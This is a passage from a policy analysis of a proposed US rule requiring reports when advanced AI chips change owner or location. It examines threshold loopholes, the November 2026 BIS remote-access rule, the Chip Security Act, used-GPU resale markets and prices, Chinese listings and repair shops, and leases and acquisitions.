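The draft's reporting deadline would need rewording because, read literally, it can pass before a seller has anything to report. Suppose a seller sends 40 servers abroad each month from January to March. The total passes 100 only in March, but the January sale had to be reported by the end of February, when the total was 80. BIS could fix this by setting the deadline from the month when the total passes 100.

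The draft also uses "exports" twice where it seems to mean all transfers, perhaps because Grunewald and Fist started from the rule on cameras. A company in Malaysia that sold servers to another Malaysian company could argue that it had exported nothing.

### Would small distributors report?

Grunewald and Fist expect small distributors to comply because reporting is manageable and failing to report is risky. A company that sells few chips can fill in the spreadsheet by hand. A distributor in a third country that failed to report would violate US export rules and risk heavy penalties. BIS could also put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may supply to it, and advise Nvidia and other firms to drop it from their distribution networks.

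The threat of losing supplies should work on a distributor that depends on Nvidia for next year's stock. It is weaker against a reseller that buys used servers from cloud companies, because those companies would have to cut the reseller off too. It hardly affects a company set up for a single deal. Grunewald and Fist describe press interviews in which most of the Chinese chip sellers confirmed that they used overseas shell companies.

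Penalties deter only if someone notices the missing report. Prosecutions under Washington State's background check law were rare, and BIS has little capacity to enforce reporting better abroad. Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and acknowledge that smugglers outside US jurisdiction rarely face penalties.

They do propose another way to detect violations, a program that would pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. Foreign citizens would be eligible, so a warehouse worker in Singapore who knew of an unreported sale would have a reason to tell BIS. However, the suggested minimum of $1 million for a violation to earn an award could leave out the smallest sellers.

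### How much a seller could move without reporting

A seller can transfer up to 100 items every three months, or about 400 a year, without reporting. Because the draft counts transfers over any three months, a seller who transfers 100 items in late March and another 100 in early April would have to report. Texas's limit on car sales resets each calendar year, so a seller there can group sales in late December and early January.

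The draft has no rule for counting a server that contains eight GPUs as eight items. A GPU card is a chip mounted on a circuit board, so it should count as an assembly under 4A090, and a server is a computer, which has the same code. The limit is 400 GPUs a year if each card is an item, but 3,200 if each server is. At the $50,000 a chip that one smuggler reportedly charged, 400 GPUs are worth $20 million and 3,200 are worth $160 million.

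Counting servers would also make the sales reports that owners do file less informative. The draft calls for one serial number per item, so a report on a server might identify the machine but none of the GPUs inside it.

The draft also leaves out 3A090, the classification code for bare chips, so if BIS put some cards under that code, their owners could sell any number without a report. Some servers may have a code ending in ".z", which BIS uses for goods that it lists elsewhere, for instance as encryption equipment, but that perform like 3A090 or 4A090 items. A BIS rule of November 2026 covers the .z codes as well as 3A090 and 4A090, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A notification rule would have to cover all of these codes too, or sellers would have a reason to look for a code outside it.

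Grunewald and Fist's own estimate of smuggling, which can be used to test the threshold, assumes that the average vendor of smuggled chips sells between 17 and 1,000 a month. The lower figure matches the average of about 200 chips a year in the news reports they collected. Those reports also include single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, which would exceed the threshold however BIS counted.

| GPUs sold per month | Per quarter | If each card is an item | If each eight-GPU server is an item |
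|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 51 | No report | No report (about 6 servers) |
| 100 | 300 | Report | No report (about 38 servers) |
| 250 | 750 | Report | No report (about 94 servers) |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Report | Report (375 servers) |

The average vendor in those news reports would be exempt by either count, but this does not show that most vendors would be. The range from 17 to 1,000 reflects Grunewald and Fist's uncertainty about the average, not how sales are spread among vendors. They also suspect that journalists hear more about large orders.

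These vendors sell to buyers in China and would probably not report at any threshold. The exemption matters more for the resellers in third countries who supply them. In Grunewald and Fist's model, smugglers' shell companies each buy a fairly small number of chips from such resellers. A reseller with ten of these customers might well pass 100 items and have to report all ten sales, but one with two or three might not.

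The threshold hardly matters for the other kind of smuggling they modeled, in which a real cloud company in Southeast Asia orders 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and passes on 40 to 99 percent of them. The supplier would have to report those orders, so BIS would know who had bought the chips. But it wouldn't know that the company had moved them unless it asked for proof of their location.

### Domestic sales, brokers and split orders

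Suppose a US cloud company sells 500 used eight-GPU servers to a US reseller. The draft doesn't require a report, because the sale involves no foreign place or entity. If the reseller then sells 200 of the servers to a company in Taiwan, it has to report the sale, and BIS learns the serial numbers and the buyer's name. If it sells 90 a quarter instead, 2,880 GPUs a year can leave the country without appearing in the database.

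Domestic sales would do less harm if the first seller to send the chips abroad always reported it, but a smuggler can register a company in Delaware, buy servers there from a cloud company and ship them abroad without telling anyone. The cloud company, the last honest owner, would have no duty to name the buyer.

The draft does not define "foreign entity" either, so the American subsidiary of a Chinese company might count as a domestic buyer. BIS has handled this problem elsewhere by looking at where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

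Brokers who never own the chips would have no duty to report under the draft, since only the previous owner must. An honest owner would still report the sale, but the spreadsheet has no column for the broker. If a broker arranged for ten owners to sell 90 servers each in one quarter, 7,200 GPUs would change hands. Each owner would be below the threshold, and BIS would not see that one person had arranged all ten sales.

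Grunewald and Fist may not have intended this. Their main text assigns the report to "anyone who initiates a transaction", which could include a broker, but the legal text in their appendix assigns it to the owner. The appendix is clearer, because under the main text a buyer, a seller and a broker could each claim that another had initiated the deal. It would be simple to keep the owner's duty and add one for brokers, as the law on pill presses does. The broker's total would then have to include every sale it arranged.

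A seller could also spread sales over several companies. The draft doesn't say whose items count toward the 100. The natural reading is that each company has a separate total. Three companies with the same owner could then together sell 300 servers a quarter, or 9,600 GPUs a year, without a report.

Transfers between affiliates count as changes of ownership, so a company abroad that already holds 300 servers and hands 100 to each of two sister companies has transferred 200 and must report them. The company could avoid this report by buying through all three companies from the start. The supplier would then have to report the sales to all three, and BIS might notice that they shared an address, but it would receive no report of what they did with the servers afterward.

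A combined total for companies under common control would be hard to apply when front companies hide their owners, but an investigator who linked the companies would have proof of a violation.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now imposes a narrower reporting duty. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. No license is needed if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met".

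Morrison Foerster explains that the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. A Malaysian company that resells a server inside Malaysia could therefore have to report the sale, although it never exported anything. As with pill presses, an occasional seller has the same duty as a dealer.

The November rule also gives sellers more reason to report than Grunewald and Fist's draft does. It lets sellers skip the license only if they file a report, so a seller who doesn't file has presumably made an unlicensed transfer. That is a more serious violation than breaking a reporting rule, which is all the seller would have done under the draft. Honest sellers also benefit because filing a report should be quicker than waiting for a license.

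The reports cover only buyers tied to US-headquartered companies, probably the ones BIS worries about least. For other buyers in the five countries, BIS has to rely on license applications, which smugglers will avoid or falsify. Grunewald and Fist named Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan as likely places for export violations, but Taiwan is not among the five. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries, but smugglers can move to a new one faster than BIS can collect evidence about it.

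Most of the rule concerns remote access. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in another country without the chips changing owner or location, and Grunewald and Fist's draft would not require anyone to report that. Export rules did not forbid it either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, presents the change as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

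Two features of this part would be useful in a notification rule. First, it applies to whoever has the chips, including a secondhand owner who took no part in the original export. Second, its threshold is hard to avoid by splitting up the chips. A license is required if a data center provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (about 760 H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each) to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centers that operate as one networked system count together. The threshold also measures computing power, so it makes no difference whether the chips are in cards or servers.

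The rule also supports Grunewald and Fist's belief that BIS could act without Congress. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

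An older reporting duty applies much earlier in a chip's life. *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), a BIS rule, increased reporting by chip factories on transactions with newer customers who may pose a higher risk of diversion. These reports can reveal a suspicious chip designer, but not what a reseller does with a server three years later.

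### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would instead require a report when a chip cannot be accounted for, whether or not anyone has sold it. As Grunewald and Fist describe the version introduced in May 2025, restricted chips would have needed location verification within six months, and exporters would then have had to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

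A later proposal weakened this duty. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered to the annual defense bill on June 28, gave the Commerce Department a year to write a final rule that "may include a reporting requirement". The department could require every exported chip to have a security mechanism without requiring anyone to report when the mechanism failed.

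The same amendment would let the department build much of what Grunewald and Fist want. The department could record each exported product's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in the product's "sale", "distribution" or "export", among other activities. That wording is broad enough to include a broker who never owns the chips. But these powers are optional as well, so the department would not have to create the record if it considered it too expensive or too unpopular with industry.

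The amendment has no minimum quantity, so even a company that exports one server would need a security mechanism on it, and splitting an order would not avoid the requirement. But like the committee's version, the amendment does not cover sales within the United States.

The amendment lets the department decide who must report a failed check, but requires it to seek public views on which categories of persons to cover. The original exporter might have no idea who owns a chip that fails a check years later, after several resales. If the current owner had to report, a smuggler would have to report himself. The chip's designer seems the best choice. Grunewald and Fist suggest that designers keep an up-to-date list of chips and buyers, and tell BIS whenever a notable batch goes missing. BIS would then depend much less on the honesty of small resellers.

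This works only if the department chooses signals from the chip rather than inspections or company statements, the bill's other options. A US-headquartered company that vouched for its chips would have to keep control of them until disposal, so its statements would no longer cover a server it sold to an independent reseller. Rehman objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections rather than random ones, which would give the holder of smuggled chips time to move them before the auditors arrived.

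As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March, and the full House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, Newsroom America listed the act as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills. If these are the three bills Newsroom America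 listed, the Chip Security Act is likely to pass in some form. Whether the reporting duty will be compulsory depends on the final text, which was due within days.

### A lower threshold

Grunewald and Fist's draft could cover small sellers if BIS lowered the threshold. BIS could judge how low to set it by calculating how many sellers, each staying just within the limit, it would take to move 140,000 chips in a year, the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

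| Most a seller can transfer per quarter without a report | GPUs per seller per year | Sellers needed to move 140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 eight-GPU servers | 3,200 | 44 |
| 100 GPUs | 400 | 350 |
| 10 GPUs | 40 | 3,500 |
| 1 GPU | 4 | 35,000 |

Grunewald and Fist assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors were selling smuggled chips into China. That many vendors could handle the entire trade while each stayed below the threshold if BIS counts servers, but it would take more than twice the highest assumed number if BIS counts GPUs. Counting GPUs would therefore make it much harder for smugglers to stay below the threshold, without adding work for people who sell single cards.

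A vendor who sells 200 GPUs a year, or 50 a quarter, would still be exempt. This matters because smugglers can combine many small server orders into a much larger cluster in China, as Grunewald and Fist themselves warn. With a threshold of ten GPUs, anyone who exported two full servers in a quarter would have to report, and smugglers would need thousands of separate sellers to avoid reporting.

The burden of paperwork is a weaker objection for chips than for guns. A private gun owner who pays a dealer $40 to process the sale of a $500 pistol gives up 8 percent of the price. A vendor with 17 chips to report each month would fill in 17 rows, which at five minutes each would take less than an hour and a half. Those chips would be worth $850,000 at smugglers' prices. Older chips sell for much less, but even at $2,000 each, 17 of them would be worth $34,000.

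Learning the rule is a bigger burden than following it. A university that sends two old cards to a partner abroad may not know what an ECCN is and would have no routine for a report it might file once in five years. With a threshold of one GPU, many violations would be innocent mistakes. BIS would have to spend part of its enforcement budget of about $55 million separating these from deliberate violations, or ignore small cases, which smugglers would soon notice. A very low threshold might also catch people who sell powerful gaming cards to foreign buyers. Huizenga's amendment avoids this by excluding products not designed or marketed for data centers.

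Reporting changes of location would cause the most unnecessary work. Under the draft's definition, moving a few servers to the building next door would count as a change of location. With a threshold of ten GPUs, a cloud company in Japan could be filing reports every month about chips that never left its control. BIS could apply the low threshold to changes of owner and moves to another country, and leave the threshold at 100 or higher for moves within one country by the same owner.

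Lowering the threshold would probably increase the number of people reporting by a larger factor than the number of chips reported, because large distributors handle so much of the trade. A database could easily hold the extra records, but the new reporters would need help with forms and codes. Having them email spreadsheets to BIS, as Grunewald and Fist propose, would become awkward. An online form that rejected invalid serial numbers would save work for both reporters and BIS.

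The best argument for a low threshold is that BIS would need less evidence to penalize an unreported sale. Suppose a distributor reports selling 200 servers to a company in Singapore, and 80 of them later turn up in China. Under the draft, the Singapore company could say that it sold the 80 to a local buyer whose name it no longer has, and that it had no duty to report so small a sale. BIS would have to disprove this from the company's own records, if the company kept any. If the threshold were ten GPUs, the company would have had to report the sale whoever the buyer was, and BIS could penalize it for not reporting without proving that it knew where the servers were going.

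## Market evidence: how used data-center GPUs are resold

The number of chips that small sellers could sell without a report depends partly on how owners get rid of old hardware. No government agency seems to count sales of used data-center GPUs. Nearly all the figures come from companies that trade in GPUs and benefit if the market looks large or prices look high. These companies' offers are better evidence than their figures of who sells used chips, in what form and in what quantities.

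### From data centers to disposal firms and brokers

According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, the main suppliers of used data-center GPUs are "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell old chips when they install new ones. Companies that give up AI projects and some bitcoin miners also sell chips. The main buyers are smaller cloud companies that rent out computing power.

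Hyperscalers often sell used GPUs through firms that dispose of corporate IT equipment. These firms test the hardware, wipe data and resell what works. Exit Technologies' *Buy Used A100 80G For less* lists the A100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, as single cards, eight-GPU servers or pallets of servers. The company asks buyers to request quotes in multiples of eight, so eight GPUs is probably its usual minimum lot.

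Specialist brokers and resellers handle a wider range of sale sizes. According to ServerPartDeals' *Sell your data center professional GPUs*, the company buys single cards, whole servers and large lots, and its suppliers include disposal firms and other resellers. A chip can therefore pass through two or three traders before anyone uses it again. At the larger end, Core 4's *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* offers 240 GPUs in three racks for about $2.6 million.

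Core 4 also sells on eBay, where lots vary widely in size. In October 2026 it advertised 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Philpot found a used circuit board with eight A100s on the same site for about $14,500. Traders have also started marketplaces only for AI hardware. One of them, Compute Exchange, opened a section for used GPUs in July 2026 and said buyers had requested from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026)). The company did not say how many sales had been completed.

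Server makers could also take back old machines and resell them, but the number of GPUs returned this way does not appear to be public. A notification rule would work well for these resales, because the maker should already have each server's serial number.

Insolvency auctions are even harder to document. Some insolvent owners may use disposal firms, since a customer testimonial on Exit Technologies' site mentions bankruptcy. But there seems to be no well-documented auction of a large AI cluster, so it is hard to judge what a typical lot would contain. An auction could put a company's whole fleet on sale at once. The liquidator would also have no future supplies from Nvidia to lose, so BIS's threat to have a seller cut off would do little to deter it.

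### Cards, modules and racks

Some data-center GPUs are standard cards that fit a slot in many ordinary servers, and an individual can mail one to a buyer. The buyer needs a server with strong airflow because the card usually has no fan, but plenty of companies and laboratories have such servers.

Other GPUs are modules, which Nvidia calls SXM. A module has no ordinary connector and must be mounted on a matching board, usually with seven others. The board goes into a server built for it. Core 4's three racks contain such modules, and its offer shows how much other equipment they need: 30 liquid-cooled servers that run on a 48-volt supply, a fourth rack to distribute the coolant, 30 network switches and more than 200 cables. A buyer who wanted only eight of the GPUs would have to find another way to power and cool them.

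Nvidia's newest systems are even harder to break up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* describes racks that Dell delivered with 72 GPUs and 36 central processors already installed. Data Center Dynamics' *Lambda installs GB200 NVL72 rack at hydrogen powered data center* reports that an earlier version drew more than 110 kilowatts. That is more than twice what a typical American house's electrical connection can carry. IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU prices* puts the price of the newer version at $3 million to $6.5 million.

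| Form | What the buyer needs | Could an individual realistically sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard card | A compatible server with enough airflow | Yes, one at a time |
| Loose module | A matching board and server | Yes, but to few buyers |
| Eight-GPU server | Data-center power and cooling | Occasionally; most sellers are companies |
| 72-GPU rack | Liquid cooling and over 100 kilowatts | No |

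So one-off resales by individuals will mostly involve standard cards. A smuggler who bought one card from each seller would need 9,600 purchases to match Core 4's eBay listing. Individuals making one-off sales are the closest equivalent to private gun sellers, and they probably account for a tiny share of the chips that change hands.

The GPUs' physical form does less to stop an organized buyer. Philpot's eBay example was a board with its modules still attached, which someone with the right server could use. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese retailers advertise servers from Chinese makers with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests that smugglers bring in modules or cards and workshops in China install them. Large units also create a problem for the 100-item threshold in Grunewald and Fist's draft rule. If BIS counted a 72-GPU rack as one item, a company could export 7,200 GPUs a quarter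 without a report.

### What sellers ask for them

Estimates of used GPU prices have to rely largely on asking prices. The table below combines Philpot's figures with those from four other sources: Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price index, and the indicative prices in Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*. HOBI disposes of IT equipment, and Stoa runs a marketplace for dealers. The H100 is the successor to the A100. The table divides prices for eight-GPU servers by eight.

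| Source | Hardware | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mobile Company | A100 on the secondary market | $2,800–4,500 |
| Philpot | A100, from a refurbished 40 GB unit to an 80 GB card | $7,800–18,900 |
| Stoa | A100, 80 GB | $9,490 |
| HOBI | Retired H100 | $15,000–20,000 |
| Philpot | H100 in a used server | $18,750–22,500 |
| Stoa | H100 module | $25,860 |
| Hashrate Index | H100 in a refurbished server | $30,750 |

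Some of the spread in prices reflects differences in what is being sold. PC Server and Parts' *Used GPU server buying guide 2026* warns that prices vary widely depending on whether the GPU is a card or a module, whether it has been tested, and what warranty it has. A GPU in a server also comes with processors, memory and storage, all of which became more expensive in late 2025. Even a single seller, Core 4, asks about $6,200 a GPU for its 300 racks and $10,800 for its three.

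But the sellers also contradict each other about how much of its price a typical A100 keeps. Standard Mobile Company's resale range is 19 to 45 percent of the $10,000 to $15,000 it gives as the A100's 2023 price. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs*, a page that encourages owners to sell, claims that A100s keep 60 to 80 percent of their purchase price. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, cautions that the published figures are asking prices and vendors' own ranges, so they do not establish a discount for the whole market. Philpot notes that private deals can close well below these figures.

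Timing may explain the gap between the two H100 server prices. Philpot's range dates from early 2026. The higher figure is the median vendor asking price from Hashrate Index, which also published Philpot's guide. Prices were probably rising in between. A resale price index from the broker Barkr, adjusted for the mix of models, reached a record 118 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. The index relies partly on Barkr's own deals, which outsiders cannot check, but rental prices show the same trend. In November, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that the rent for an H100 had risen by nearly 60 percent in a year.

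The lack of recorded sales matters more for a notification rule than the disagreement over prices, because BIS has no independent record of the used market to check reports against.

### How long operators keep their chips

Cloud providers' records suggest that GPUs stay in service much longer than Standard Mobile Company claims. The company says that the largest technology companies are already removing clusters "barely two years old" and that operators now replace their hardware in under three years. According to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), Google shut down its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft had withdrawn its V100s eight years after that chip's launch. GPUs that the companies bought after launch served for less time. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029 (Tom's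 Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

Wear does not force owners to retire GPUs early either. Zeoli cites a research cluster, Delta, that replaced six of its roughly 1,050 GPUs during data collection. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for A100s and 0.82 percent for H100s. The often-quoted 9 percent failure rate comes from Meta's count of interruptions to a training run, most of which did not require a new GPU.

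The two accounts are compatible if the first owner sells early and someone else keeps using the chip. A GPU that works for eight years and changes owner every three would be resold twice. The longer chips last, the more resales a notification rule has to capture. Long chip lives also mean a rule starting now would take years to cover most chips in use.

Estimates of future supply are rough. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion but has not published its method. That value would represent between 930,000 and 1.5 million chips at the company's own A100 prices, but only 210,000 if they were all H100s at $20,000 each. Philpot starts from new purchases. Hyperscalers spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs at an average of about $35,000 each, which comes to about 8.6 million GPUs a year. If operators sell after three or four years,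 as Philpot assumes, these GPUs would reach the used market around 2028 to 2030. If operators keep them for seven years, a GPU bought in 2026 would not reach the market until 2033.

In 2026, scarcity has given owners a reason to delay selling. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had booked all the new rental capacity due to open before August or September. A glut could quickly reverse that incentive. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* compares GPUs with used Teslas, which lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after Tesla cut its new-car prices. A similar fall would make old accelerators affordable to many more small buyers, who could later resell them. It would also make the cost of paperwork a larger share of each sale's value.

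### Listings and repair shops in China

Buying, selling and repairing banned Nvidia GPUs is legal in China, so sellers there can advertise. In late 2024, Grunewald and Fist searched Baidu Tieba, a forum where people also trade goods, and two large shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao. They used software to find possible listings, then checked each by hand. They found 132 listings for export-controlled hardware, 57 for servers and 75 for cards. Some Tieba sellers also stated how many GPUs they had in stock, an average of about 1,200 for server sellers and 400 for card sellers.

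Grunewald and Fist put the total stock implied by these listings at around 100,000 H100s. Applying the Tieba averages to every listing gives about the same figure (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400). The total therefore depends on the assumption that sellers on JD.com and Taobao, who gave no figures, hold as much as those on Tieba. A single seller who exaggerated their stock could also raise the averages considerably.

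The two researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and they suspect that some listings are fake or offer counterfeits. Wall Street Journal reporters had earlier identified about 70 sellers and verified 25. If the same share of the 132 listings were real, the implied stock would fall to about 35,000, though an unverified seller may still be genuine. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and two of them could advertise the same servers, so some stock may be counted more than once. The count could also be too low, because the largest buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers rather than use these sites. The listings are good evidence that banned chips were easy to find, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many there were.

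Repair volumes give a separate indication of how many restricted GPUs are in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen firms that fix mainly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and another up to 200, for a combined maximum of 8,400 a year. Industry sources said that a GPU usually runs for two to five years before it needs a repair, so these two firms alone could serve between 17,000 and 42,000 GPUs. Delta's replacement rates would imply more than a million, which is hard to believe. Either many of the repairs must be for minor faults such as broken fans, or the GPUs in China must fail much more often than Delta's. Some of the A100s may also have arrived before the ban.

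These shops complicate any record based on serial numbers. GamersNexus found repairers who salvage components from the circuit boards of dead GPUs. If a disposal firm reported a broken GPU as scrap and a workshop then used its chip on another board, BIS would list a working chip as destroyed. A notification rule would need to cover broken GPUs as well as working ones, or require proof that the chip itself had been destroyed.

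### Which chips are worth smuggling

Price differences suggest that smugglers have much more to gain from new chips than from old ones. By June 2026, the price of A100 servers in China had tripled to as much as $82,000 (James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Eight A100s cost about $50,000 at the price Core 4 asks for its 300 racks, leaving at most $32,000 for everyone involved. They cost $87,000 at the price of its three-rack cluster, leaving no profit.

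Servers with eight B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, are far more lucrative than the A100s. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices in Shenzhen of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Hashrate Index gives a median price of $544,280 for a new server, so one could sell for up to $2.9 million more than it cost, about 90 times the best margin on the A100s.

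This premium is recent. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected for 2024, smuggled chips appeared to cost little more than legal ones. According to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), traders told the Financial Times that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (about $560,000) around the end of 2025 and more than twice that by June. James attributes the rise in black-market prices to a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs. Stricter enforcement may therefore have made chips harder to get while raising profits for the smugglers who still get through.

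For now, a smuggler who can get new servers through a front company has little reason to collect used A100s. The main risk will come when today's most advanced chips reach the used market, which will happen sooner if an owner of B300s goes bankrupt or decides that reselling them is more profitable than running them.

### Could a few companies report for everyone?

If most used chips pass through a small number of companies, BIS could require those companies to report and worry less about occasional sellers. Nobody has published market shares, so the evidence that sales are this concentrated is indirect. A few hyperscalers own much of the hardware, and one reseller can offer 9,600 GPUs in a single listing. Hashrate Index finds dozens of vendors that publish prices for GPU servers. Even if several times as many vendors don't publish prices, BIS would have far fewer companies to supervise than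 ATF, which had 46,072 licensed gun dealers in 2025.

Stoa describes a more scattered market, in which brokers, operators and resellers each see only part of the supply and arrange deals through private messages and spreadsheets. Stoa sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in describing the market this way. But Philpot also mentions private deals, and brokers don't need a license. A few large traders probably handle most of the volume in the used market, and many small ones handle the rest.

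Disposal firms and resellers are better placed to report than general marketplaces. Core 4 gives a one-year warranty on refurbished hardware, so it presumably tracks which unit went to which customer. eBay can see the payment for a single card, but a buyer spending $60 million will probably inspect the racks, negotiate and pay by bank transfer, and eBay would then not learn whether the sale went through. eBay could also stop listing accelerators to avoid the reporting duty, as it did with pill presses, while a company that depends on reselling GPUs could not drop them as easily. Specialized marketplaces could report too. Stoa, for example, says it verifies both parties, holds the payment until delivery and records each step of the sale.

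Reports from these companies would miss direct sales between operators. BIS could close most of that gap by also requiring large operators to report every accelerator they dispose of, with its serial number and the buyer's name. When an operator used a disposal firm, BIS would receive a report from each company and could check for mismatches. Operators have time to prepare for this. Re-Teck, a disposal firm, already argues that they should plan the second life of AI hardware before they switch it on (Vincent (2026), *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

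Chinese marketplaces would not take part in reporting, because the sales are legal there and BIS has no authority over the sellers. The reporting would therefore have to happen before the chips left companies that BIS can regulate. A front company could still buy from an honest disposal firm, but BIS would then have the serial numbers and could ask to see the machines.

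## Contracts and filings: chips that change hands inside servers, leases and acquisitions

Even if disposal firms and resellers reported every used accelerator they sold, BIS would learn only about sales. A company can use thousands of accelerators without buying any, by leasing servers, renting capacity in someone else's data center or taking over the company that owns them. The evidence on these deals comes mostly from press releases, company accounts and leaked contracts, which often identify the parties and the price but seldom show where the chips are.

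### Title, possession and control

The buyer of a pistol normally gets three things at once: title (legal ownership), physical possession and the power to decide how to use it. Business contracts often separate them. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore owns 200 eight-GPU servers, enough to exceed the threshold in Grunewald and Fist's draft rule even if BIS counts each server as one item. The company could do any of the following:

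| What happens | Who then holds title | Who has the servers | Who decides on use | What the draft rule would record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sells the servers | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | New owner, and new address if they move |
| It sells the whole data center with its equipment | Buyer | Buyer, or an operator it hires | Buyer, within existing customers' contracts | New owner |
| It leases the servers to a customer, who takes them away | Cloud company | Customer | Customer | New address only |
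| It rents out their computing power | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Nothing |
| It sells them to a finance company and leases them back | Finance company | Cloud company | Cloud company | New owner |
| It borrows money against them | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, within the loan's terms | Nothing |
| It defaults, and the lender seizes and sells them | Whoever buys from the lender | The same buyer | The same buyer | New owner, if the cloud company reports it |
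| Another company buys it | Cloud company | Cloud company | New parent company | Possibly a new owner |

Under the draft, reporting depends mostly on who holds title to the chips and the address where they are kept. A report would therefore be required when a finance company becomes the owner on paper, even though the same staff keep running the same servers, but not when a new customer takes over all the computing power.

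Even an ordinary sale can be hard to recognize if the chips are a small part of the contract. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies sanctions violations, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and were bundled into contracts worth several million dollars. Someone who searched only for large GPU purchases would have missed them.

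A data center can also be sold without its chips, because the building and the chips may have different owners. RiCloud Corp., a subsidiary of the Hong Kong-listed company Yuxing InfoTech, agreed to sell land and property in the United States for $110 million and lease them back until the sale closed. The deal lapsed in March 2026, according to Stock News' *Yuxing Infotech (08005) Calls Off Sale of US Land and Property* (2026). Had it gone through, the site's change of ownership alone would not have led to a report under the draft, which requires one only if the chips themselves move or change owner.

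### When a lease amounts to a sale

The draft's definition of an ownership change excludes "temporary changes in possession such as loans and leases", where a loan means lending the hardware, not lending money against it. The definition of a location change is broader. Grunewald and Fist include temporary moves for an exhibition, demonstration or test unless BIS exempts them. Sending servers to a trade fair for three days would therefore count as a change, as presumably would bringing them back, but leasing them to a new customer for five years would not if they stayed in the same building.

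Excluding leases matters less when the leased servers move to a new address. If the Singapore company leased its 200 servers to a customer in Malaysia and shipped them there, it would have to report the new address and who owned or ran the site. BIS would probably learn who had the servers. But if the customer later passed them to another company in the same building, the chips' owner and address would stay the same, and BIS's record would be out of date.

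The draft also doesn't specify how long a "temporary" change can last. Many accelerators stay in service for about eight years but lose much of their value sooner. A seller who wanted to avoid reporting a new owner could offer a five-year lease with an option to buy the servers for a dollar at the end. The lessee would have the servers for most of their useful life, and the reportable sale would happen only when they were worth little.

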